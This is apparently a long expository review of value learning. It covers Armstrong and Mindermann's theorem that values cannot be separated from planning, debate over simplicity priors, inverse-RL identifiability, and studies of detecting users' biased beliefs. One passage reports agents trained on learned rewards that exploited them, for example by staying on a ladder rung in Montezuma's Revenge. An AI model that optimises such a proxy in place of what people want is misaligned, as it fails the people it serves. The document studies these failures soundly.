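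Proposition 7 is that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. To see why, start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Run its planner on its reward function, which gives the policy π. Then wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward function of zero. The result is the indifferent pair, and it cost only a little extra code. The greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches π, together with a short search for the highest score, and the anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. So, writing K for complexity,

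K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

Proposition 8 concerns the sign flip. Since negating a pair is one of the cheap conversions, and negating it again restores the original,

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

The saver who wants money and the saver who wants to be rid of it are thus about equally simple.

How much these propositions show depends on the size of c, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how low c must be. The reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity also asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the draft. If each bit halves the weight, a gap of only 20 bits makes one account about a million times more probable than another. This is not much of a worry for the sign flip, because a program that picks the highest-scoring action and scores it by money held needn't be any shorter than one that picks the lowest-scoring action and scores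 it by money owed. It is more serious for the degenerate pairs, because a small but consistent advantage for the intended pair could be enough for a learner to find it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising slow programs. The greedy pair looks slow, because it has to run the whole policy again to score each available action. In an appendix, they try two measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair passes both, since it runs the policy once and ignores the reward function. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the proof, which is only a sketch, has to assume that the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code only wraps a policy, and run the policy directly.

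Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one half of each degenerate pair contains almost nothing. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as a saver who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### The claim that the intended account is complicated

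Propositions 7 and 8 don't rule out that the intended pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally that it isn't (Conjecture 9). They can't prove this without first defining a "reasonable" account of a person, and they suspect that such a definition would already solve the problem.

Their main argument is that the intended pair contains a great deal of detail about human error. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair must include this anchoring bias and also specify how strong it is in each person and each situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

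They add that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because it depends on who is judging. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of the saver's errors would therefore contain information about the culture and even the mood of whoever wrote it. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

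The draft contained a formal theorem about this, which the same reviewer criticised for relying on a strong and unjustified assumption. The reviewer found the reasons for the assumption in the authors' response convincing. In the published version, the claim is only a conjecture.

### Kokotajlo's objection from physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if this argument showed that simplicity can't find a person's values, it would also show that simplicity can't find the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by splitting it into laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E then happens, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. A programmer could build either version from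 the true laws and conditions with a little extra code. The true laws are also complicated and contain more information than a list of events, and physicists have not finished finding them.

Degenerate physics would cause harm. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have been launched if the launch codes had been posted online. A system that had learned the law "E happens" would change the initial conditions, keep the law, and conclude that posting the codes would have been safe.

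Kokotajlo then hypothesized that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, a possibility Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled out. If so, the shortest program for the policy π already contains the intended planner and reward function, and each degenerate pair is slightly longer because it is that program plus a wrapper. The intended pair could be enormously complicated, as long as the alternatives are more complicated. The pair contains more information than the policy, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the same is true of any particular way of generating the policy.

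Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis, but one of his examples shows what believing it would involve. A donor says that they want the poor to do well, but gives little, makes sure that people notice, and chooses ineffective charities. The donor may really care about the poor, but then each of these failings needs its own explanation. A much simpler account is that the donor wants others, and themselves, to believe that they care, which explains all three. He points out that anyone who concludes that the donor doesn't care is using something like Occam's razor to infer values, while anyone who thinks the more complicated account is true should doubt that the razor is enough.

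Sincere people fall short of their principles in many unrelated ways, through tiredness, vanity, ignorance and habit, and listing them takes a long program. A learner that always chose the shorter account would therefore tend to interpret weakness as insincerity. If a saver refuses interest, citing concern for borrowers, but also owns shares in a payday lender, the learner would probably conclude, sometimes correctly, that the saver only wants to look principled.

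### The replies to Kokotajlo

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that simplicity works well for prediction and fails only at dividing behaviour into values and planning. Even the degenerate pairs predict the saver perfectly. He granted that simplicity alone might also fail to give laws that answer questions about what would have happened. If it succeeded there, he thought, it would be because physics really does run on a simple rule that holds whatever the starting conditions. But he would be astonished if human behaviour really came from a reward function in the head. He also expected a great many decompositions to be about as complex as the correct one, so the correct one would be the simplest only by luck. Kokotajlo replied that simplicity can still choose between theories of similar complexity. For example, it favours a good theory over the same theory with a pointless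 twist added.

Armstrong answered that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, but a value learner would have the complete policy and still have to decide how to divide it. He also argued that the intended pair determines both the policy and how far the person falls short in every situation. Degenerate pairs do too, but trivially, because each makes the shortfall the same everywhere. He compared a degenerate pair to a compressed file that unpacks into a picture, and the intended pair to one that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, intricate one. The second file has to be larger unless there is an easy way to compute the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point at issue, because his hypothesis implies that there is such a way. Armstrong accepted that there might be, but took the failure to find one as evidence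 against it.

Another participant suggested using what people say about themselves. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now" seems to be describing the division between values and planning directly. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour, and the listener has to decide whether the speaker is sincere and correct. By the same reasoning, what the saver says about interest is part of the policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it.

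### What is proved

Theorem 1 and the regret bound are proved, and the sign flip and Proposition 7 are proved for any reasonable language. But Proposition 7 shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, and a learner might be able to exploit a small difference in complexity. Nobody has proved that the intended pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and Kokotajlo is right that the three arguments for this are weak. Armstrong's comparison with compressed files is better, but it assumes there is no easy way to compute human error from human behaviour, and the evidence for that is mainly that people have tried and failed.

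Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends mostly on the sign flip. Kokotajlo objected that if simplicity can't separate a pair from its negation, it must fail equally everywhere else, since anyone can add a double negation to any theory. That is true, but it rarely matters in physics, where two theories that differ only by a cancelled minus sign give the same predictions and physicists can use either. The two explanations of the saver's behaviour also give the same predictions, but an assistant that adopts one will protect the saver's money, while an assistant that adopts the other will get rid of it.

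Armstrong develops this point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. People often attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it, and then the simplest attribution that works is good enough. But a value learner attributes preferences to a person in order to satisfy them, and a simple attribution may be a poor guide to what would satisfy them. Kokotajlo expected better theories of the brain to divide it into many parts. He thought people would then argue, perhaps endlessly, about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

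### The assumptions people share

People regularly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Because the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, about which values a human being is likely to have and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

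In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already agree about things like when someone is angry, or whether being drunk impairs judgement. He proposes extracting the assumptions behind these judgements and giving them to the learner. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because the rules people use to interpret one another are hidden inside them just as their values are, and the same behaviour fits many sets of rules. Armstrong agreed that extracting the rules was no easier than extracting the values, but thought both were possible for someone who looked inside the head.

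Anger and drunkenness are also easy cases, because nearly everyone has often seen both. People agree much less about a stranger who turns down free money. An assumption that works because most people are alike will be least reliable for someone with an unusual principle. Whether to interpret such a person charitably is a normative choice.

Engineers can also add an assumption by controlling the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which accepts the theorem as a limit on learning from behaviour alone, proposes gathering behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. A researcher could ask savers to play a banking game whose only aim is to finish with the most money. Those who mistake interest for a charge would refuse it in the game too, while many who object on principle might accept it because the money isn't real. The researcher would have to assume that players adopt the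 game's aim and make the same errors in it as they do at the bank.

### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann end with an example in which looking inside a person's head would help. Alice and Bob are playing the last round of a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot.

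A poker player may want to win money from her opponent, Bob. Or she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, in which case her reward function for this round is exactly the negative of the money-maximising one. She may judge the strength of his cards by the odds or by his manner.

| | Goes by the odds, and expects to win | Goes by Bob's confidence, and expects to lose |
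|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

When Alice calls Bob's bet, either she wants the money and trusts the odds, or she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. Her choice rules out the other two combinations of belief and motive, but it doesn't rule out any single belief or motive.

*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, an earlier version of the example, is sceptical that we could learn more about what Alice wants by asking her friends or by watching her play after she had glimpsed Bob's cards. People have strong reasons to lie about both poker tactics and attraction, and if Alice played hard for money in earlier rounds, she may have wanted Bob's final victory to feel earned. *Figuring out what Alice wants* concedes that such evidence would usually settle the matter for a human Alice, but only because observers already assume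 so much about humans. It is logically possible for an agent to want Bob yet act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, though such an agent wouldn't seem human to anyone.

An observer who can see how Alice reached her decision can distinguish the two motives. If her algorithm estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she looks like she is trying to win. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she looks like she is trying to lose, even though she calls in both cases. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out this inference, because it is about policies, and two different algorithms can produce the same policy.

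The inference works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their labels suggest. The label "chance of winning" came from a programmer, and Alice's brain has no such labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong considers a component that responds to Bob's confidence. It may be estimating how strong his hand is or, if Alice thinks he habitually bluffs, how weak it is. Armstrong suggests checking how the component learns. If its output for a given manner rises whenever Bob turns out to have had good cards, it is probably estimating the strength of his hand. An observer with similar access to the saver could look for whatever represents "charge", and check whether it drives the refusals and whether it changes when the saver reads a bank statement. Armstrong admits that reading human brains in this way is mostly science fiction for now.

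In some cases even the full algorithm isn't enough to determine an agent's values. His earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button repeatedly until an outsider flips a switch, and then press a second button. Flipping the switch could equally be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, a release from a tiresome social obligation, or a change in which button the agent enjoys. The leaflet that persuades a saver to start taking interest works much like the switch, and even a complete wiring diagram of the saver's brain would not show whether the leaflet corrected a mistake.

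## Telling a false belief from an unusual value

An observer could more easily judge whether the leaflet corrected a mistake if they knew what the saver believed before reading it. The belief that interest is a charge is false, as anyone can check in the bank's terms. Many mistaken principles rest on false beliefs like this one, so a value learner could find many of them if choices revealed beliefs and values separately. Choices usually don't, partly because people make errors, but also because different combinations of beliefs and values can explain even a perfectly rational person's choices.

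### Likely losses and dreaded losses

A rational person's choices depend on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value, and different pairs of probabilities and values can have the same product.

Suppose a bank that might fail offers two savers an interest account. Both assign a value of zero to their present, risk-free account. The first saver believes the chance of failure is 0.1 and would value failure as a loss of 100. The second believes the chance is 0.2 and would value failure as a loss of 50.

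| | First saver | Second saver |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the bank fails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Value of the outcome if it fails | −100 | −50 |
| Value of the interest if it survives | 8 | 9 |
| Overall value of the account | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8 | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 50 = −2.8 |

The 9 is 8 × 0.9/0.8. Suppose the second saver's values are always half the first saver's when the bank fails and 0.9/0.8 times the first saver's when it survives. The two savers will then agree about every account, bet and insurance policy anyone could offer them. But if the true chance of failure is 0.1, the second saver is making a mistake. With the right probability, the account is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50, or 3.1, by the second saver's own values, so the second saver should take it. The first saver already has the right probability and should keep refusing, because of an unusual dread of losing money.

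Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and values from choices, but it gets a unique answer only by treating some prizes as equally good in every state, and the answer changes with the choice of those prizes. Suppose a saver is indifferent between a ticket that pays £9 if the bank fails and one that pays £1 if it survives. If a pound is worth the same to the saver either way, this indifference implies that they put the chance of failure at 10 per cent. If they expect a failure to double the price of everything, a pound is worth half as much in that state, and the same indifference implies a chance of about 18 per cent.

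In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms within Savage's framework that let values vary with events, and the probabilities are then no longer unique. They select one set of probabilities for reasons drawn from economic theory, as the preferences alone do not determine which set to choose.

New evidence doesn't help tell the two savers apart either, as long as they agree about what it shows. Suppose the bank publishes healthy accounts, which both savers think are twice as likely to come from a bank that will survive as from one that will fail. The odds against failure go from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1 for the first saver, and from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 for the second. Both now accept the interest account, because doubling the odds against failure changes both calculations in the same proportion.

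The savers can be told apart if both adopt a regulator's estimate of 0.1, because the second then takes the account and the first still refuses. An assistant uses a similar test when it explains interest to a confused saver and watches what the saver does. The test is informative only if the saver believes the explanation, because someone who keeps refusing may have a principle or may just distrust the assistant.

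A more indirect question can isolate the values. In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) prove a theorem without assuming that any prize has a constant value. They imagine a new kind of act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For example, the learner might ask a saver to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the bank fails, and to say which prizes they would want attached to each result. Because the coin sets the probabilities, the saver's own estimate of the bank's chances doesn't affect the answer. Once the learner knows the saver's values, it can infer their beliefs from ordinary choices. But savers will never face the imagined choice, so the learner has to trust what they say they would choose.

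### Choices that look ahead

Most decisions about money also have consequences years later, which adds another ambiguity. The same behaviour fits any reward function that differs from the true one by a potential, and Rawat and Rust write out the whole family:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

In this formula, r(s, a) is the true reward for taking action a in situation s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over every s′. The potential h can assign any number to each situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much next year's rewards count compared with this year's.

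Suppose γ is 0.9 and a saver doesn't care whether they hold an interest account. Let h be 10 for holding an account and 0 for not holding one. The formula then adds 9 for opening an account, subtracts 1 for each year of keeping it, and subtracts 10 for closing it. A saver who keeps the account forever gains 9 and then loses 1 a year, and those losses, discounted to the time of opening, total 9. A saver who closes it after a year loses 10, which also discounts to 9. The losses cancel the gain in both cases, so a saver who likes opening an account, slightly dislikes keeping it and strongly dislikes closing it behaves exactly like one who doesn't care.

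This also holds for people who choose noisily. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The potential shifts the long-run value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, and noisily rational choices depend only on the differences between those values.

The equivalence no longer holds when the world changes. Suppose the bank introduces accounts that close by themselves after a year. A learner that has settled on the thrilled-but-ashamed reward function will calculate that the saver can gain 9, lose 1, and be free to gain 9 again. An assistant acting on this would open one account after another for somebody who doesn't care about any of them. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that imply the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another.

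The learner can construct one member of the family from any record of behaviour, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This fits the behaviour perfectly, and it describes someone who never needs to look ahead, because the reward for each action already reflects how likely they are to choose it. If a person saved for thirty years to pay for retirement, the learner would conclude that they enjoy making deposits.

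So far the learner has known γ and p. If it has to infer them too, it has far more unknowns than the behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust count 10 free numbers in a policy for ten situations with two actions each, and 211 in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it. A saver who turns down a two-year bond might dislike interest, expect the bank to fail, or be impatient. Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance, but Rawat and Rust cite proofs that choices can reveal it under some conditions, for example if the learner observes experts who plan over different lengths of time.

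### What extra knowledge can restore

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The learner can then estimate p from what happens and treat the beliefs as known. This is reasonable for commuters who drive the same road every day. But it rules out the correct explanation for the confused saver before the learner has seen any data, because if everybody knows what interest is, a refusal can only come from values. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods that never estimate p explicitly still assume rational expectations implicitly.

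Even when the beliefs and discount factor are known, the potential is still undetermined. A common remedy is an anchor action, whose reward the researcher already knows in every situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, because the cost of a new engine was part of the model. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Both are right. An economist predicting behaviour in an unchanged world can pick almost any anchor, but an assistant that will face new kinds of account needs a true one. If it assumed that leaving money in a plain account is worth nothing in itself, it would be wrong about a saver who regards doing so as an act of devotion.

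When rewards are known, people's choices can reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. They could separate beliefs from values, as a value learner must, because hardly anyone doubts that a professional wants to win. No one can assume with the same confidence that savers want interest.

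Changing the environment helps in the opposite case, when the person's beliefs are known and the rewards are not. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching a person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person understands both environments, so it doesn't apply to the confused saver, who understands neither.

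Sometimes the learner doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity, because every reward function in the family leads to the same prediction about a particular change. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions are robust in this way. But they find relatively little research on whether poor choices come from irrational beliefs or from an inability to optimise, a question close to the one about the saver.

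### When a means looks like an end

The saver who refuses interest for the sake of borrowers falsely believes that refusing it helps them. If a learner records the refusal as something the saver values for its own sake, it can no longer detect the error, because valuing something in that way doesn't depend on beliefs about its consequences.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, introduce the problem with the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The same choice could come from a taste or from a belief. If the person prefers the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If the person would love the ice cream but thinks vegetables are healthier, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

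One might hope that confusing means with ends would do little harm, since a system that values the means would at least start out in the right direction. Marklund and colleagues show that it can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three situations:

- an ordinary situation, worth 0;
- a stepping stone, which costs 1 for every step spent there;
- a goal, which pays a large reward M and then returns the agent to the ordinary situation.

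The agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Reaching it from the ordinary situation is slow because each attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε.

If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full trip to the goal and back takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it scores the stepping stone at 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the trip earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while standing on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore go to the stepping stone and stay there. Its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

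The general result uses the distinction between the reward r of a situation and its value V, which also includes the rewards the person expects to follow from it. A learned reward function conflates the two to degree w if, after rescaling, it equals

(1 − w) r + w V

For any fixed w above zero, maximising the learned reward gives the worst possible policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

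Ordinary preference training can produce this confusion even with unlimited data. The usual model assumes that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also care what the situation at the end of each clip will lead to. They prove that if the clips are single steps from a shared starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the three-situation example with ε at 0.01, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

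If the reward function equals V, the agent receives reward for every step it spends in a good position, so it has a reason to stay there. A potential avoids this problem because it adds reward when the agent reaches a good position and subtracts reward when the agent leaves.

Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments. Their evidence from real systems is a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high while the trained agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung once it got there. This looks very much like the stepping stone example. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth beneath a suspect's window and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think part of this behaviour has a separate cause, a learned reward for almost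 catching the suspect. They also accept that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for realistic settings. The theorem shows how bad a small confusion can be, but it doesn't predict how often that will happen.

### Inferring values from other values

If a learner knew why a person valued something, it could check whether the reason was sound. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. The proposal is mainly meant for outcomes that a person has never had a chance to react to. For example, we can know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without seeing them run away from one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about.

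In the main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A standard learner might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the learner instead represent the vaccination as valuable because Miriam expects it to prevent flu. An ordinary utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and avoiding flu, but not that she values the first because she expects it to lead to the second.

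The proposal gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that the person thinks o affects. The impact of o on x is the expected value the person attaches to x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't.

Suppose the saver who worries about borrowers values relief for a borrower at 10, thinks that refusing interest raises the chance of relief from 0.1 to 0.9, and gives up interest worth 5. The impact on the borrower is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 8, so refusing has a total value of 8 − 5, or 3. In fact, refusing makes no difference to the borrower. Correcting the saver's belief reduces the impact to 0 and the value of refusing to −5. The learner has found that the principle doesn't serve the end from which the saver derived it, without questioning that end.

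The same method might expose a fault in reasoning. If the saver refused for the borrowers' sake despite knowing that refusing does nothing for them, the formula would wrongly predict acceptance. That mismatch would suggest that the saver had made a mistake in reasoning from the goal of helping borrowers to the choice to refuse.

But the formula also contains r(o), which could explain the mismatch instead. If the saver values refusing interest at 8 for its own sake, the total is again 3, with no false belief or bad reasoning. A learner can always explain the mismatch by adjusting r(o), so to find a mistake it has to assume that r(o) is small. That assumption is false for the religious saver. Inference from shared ends is most reliable for things like scorpions. When someone holds an uncommon principle, it will tend to report an error that the person hasn't made.

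de Font-Reaulx recognises that finding a false belief doesn't settle what to do about it. The paper ends by asking whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe that smoking is nearly harmless.

### Biased users in one world, unbiased users in another

People also form beliefs from experience, which they can misperceive. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could detect this from a person's choices. They model the person as playing a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which the player repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown success rate. After each result, the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then choose the next arm by Thompson sampling, which means they randomly draw a plausible success rate for each arm from their current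 beliefs and pick the arm with the highest draw.

A biased user does all of this correctly but sees the results through a filter. In the simplest case the filter is static, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user already believes. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An arm with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

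ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A saver has two accounts, one that pays a bonus in 80 per cent of months and one that pays it in 40 per cent. The saver overlooks half the bonuses (u = 0.5, v = 0) and so experiences rates of 40 and 20 per cent. A second saver overlooks none, but has accounts that actually pay at 40 and 20 per cent. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the savers' choices cannot tell the two savers apart, however long the observation lasts.

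The proof goes one round at a time. Both savers start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of choosing each account. Whichever they choose, they have the same probability of recording a bonus. After any given record their beliefs are again identical, so the same is true of every later round. No method of classifying the savers can therefore do better than guessing, and an observer who starts out thinking it 30 per cent likely that a saver is biased will still think so after a million choices.

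In this example, the saver who overlooks bonuses still tends to choose the better account, but other filters reverse the order of the accounts. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the 80 per cent account appears to pay 40 per cent of the time and the 40 per cent account 60 per cent of the time. The saver will come to prefer the worse account, and the choices will look like those of a careful person for whom that account is better.

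The simulations agree with the theorem. Biechy and colleagues trained standard classifiers on thousands of choice histories of up to 800 rounds, and the classifiers identified biased users with an accuracy of 0.500. A filter that reversed the order was no easier to detect. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 on the same kind of task.

The result depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true rewards could soon distinguish the users. A bank's bonus payments are recorded, so an assistant with access to the accounts could compare them with the saver's choices. It couldn't do this if a "success" were something like enjoying a meal or feeling at peace with a decision. Then the saver with less rewarding accounts could equally be a person with different tastes, and by the theorem, an observer can't tell distorted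 perception from an unusual value by looking at choices.

### Exposing a bias by forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, where the filter depends on what the user already believes. This user notices every success but may mistake a failure for a success, especially when they are confident in the arm. A few early successes can make the user so confident that they misread later failures and never try anything else. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the starting beliefs, a user has a positive probability of staying with a worse arm for ever. In one simulation with four arms, users started out favouring an arm that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users were stuck on their first favourite. Measured against always choosing the best arm, biased users lost 17 times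 as much as unbiased ones.

It is still unknown whether passive observation could detect this kind of bias. An observer who can interfere can test for it by waiting until the user is confident in an arm, then making that arm fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and moves to another arm, while a user with strong confirmation bias interprets the failures as successes and keeps choosing the same arm. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can tell the two apart with any chosen error rate, provided the user was confident enough at the start.

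They tested one version in which the observer also forces the user to keep choosing the arm, and another in which the observer interferes only when the user chooses the arm freely.

| | Choices forced | Choices free |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds needed for 95 per cent accuracy | 16.1 | 27.0 |
| Average forced failures for an unbiased user | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The proof guarantees only that the forced version succeeds within 260 rounds, so the test is much faster in practice than in the worst case. In the free version, unbiased users leave the arm and so experience fewer failures, but the test is less reliable when the bias is weaker. At one setting, the free version failed to reach the target within 600 rounds, while the forced version needed about 24.

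The test can also fail completely. The saver who overlooks half the bonuses never mistakes a missing bonus for a real one, so after a forced failure this saver and an unbiased one lower their opinion of the account in the same way, and the observer learns nothing. If a static filter sometimes turns failures into successes, the two savers do respond differently to forced failures, but nobody has yet shown how large the difference is.

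Biechy and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B the record of choices and interventions and asked it to identify the biased users. At best, it gave a biased user a higher confidence score than an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time. Its yes-or-no answers were much worse, reaching only 68 per cent accuracy when the observer forced choices and 55 per cent when it didn't. The model ranked users roughly correctly but set the threshold for calling them biased in the wrong place, which better calibration might fix. When it played the user instead, it showed a similar bias. After reading about an arm's strong track record, it reported up to 35 per cent of failures as successes, though it never misreported a success.

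Biechy and colleagues say that in this test, even sixteen failures in a row would frustrate real users and reduce their trust, and some would give up. A person who abandons an option may be annoyed or tired rather than persuaded. The test also misleads exactly those users who learn well, since they conclude from staged failures that a good option is bad. Biechy and colleagues want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and say that safe tests must rely on verifiable counter-evidence in low-stakes settings to which users have consented. That leaves open whether an assistant may run even this kind of test on someone for their own good.

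The test also assumes that every user wants what the observer counts as success. Suppose an assistant tests whether a religious saver is irrationally attached to an interest-free account by withholding its monthly bonus sixteen times. The saver notices every missing payment, correctly concludes that the account no longer pays a bonus, and stays because it is free of interest. The paper's rule would classify this saver as biased for still choosing the account after the failures.

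## Building an account of human error into the learner

That rule fails for the religious saver because it assumes what the saver wants. A designer has to make some assumption about human error but can choose which one. Researchers have tried writing particular errors into the learner, having it infer the errors from data, and training it on people whose values were already known. All these methods do well in tests, but they fail in different ways when a person wants something unusual.

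### The walker who ends up at the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that accounts for two human errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which is the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that come soon. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the tendency. If k is 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so the person takes the $100.

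In their main example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she goes in there instead. A noisily rational learner can only explain this as chance. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Hyperbolic discounting explains both parts of the walk. From a distance she prefers the café, but at the door of the doughnut shop she prefers the doughnut, because she can have it immediately. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar tastes but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

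The learner considers a large set of possible walkers. Each has particular tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a value of k, a level of noise, and a type, meaning whether the walker discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they foresee it. The learner calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed route, and updates by Bayes' rule. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them. Beth's route is more ambiguous, because she may have set out for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

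Evans and colleagues had no record of a real walker's tastes, so they compared the learner with human judges. Fifty people saw three walks by the same person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges, with a margin of error of 7 points, thought so too. The judges may have been evenly split, but they weren't just counting visits. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. When other people wrote their own explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks, the three most common kinds were also the learner's top three.

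Suppose a woman takes Beth's long route because the doughnut shop's workers are on strike and she won't cross their picket line. The learner models walkers as caring only about where they eat, so it has to explain her route by temptation, a false belief about the noodle shop, or noise. It may conclude that she can hardly resist doughnuts. Human judges who hadn't heard about the strike would probably say the same, so comparing the learner with them would not expose the mistake. Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority.

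### Lost keys and misspelt words

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for errors at three levels. People can have a garbled version of their goal in mind, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something they didn't intend.

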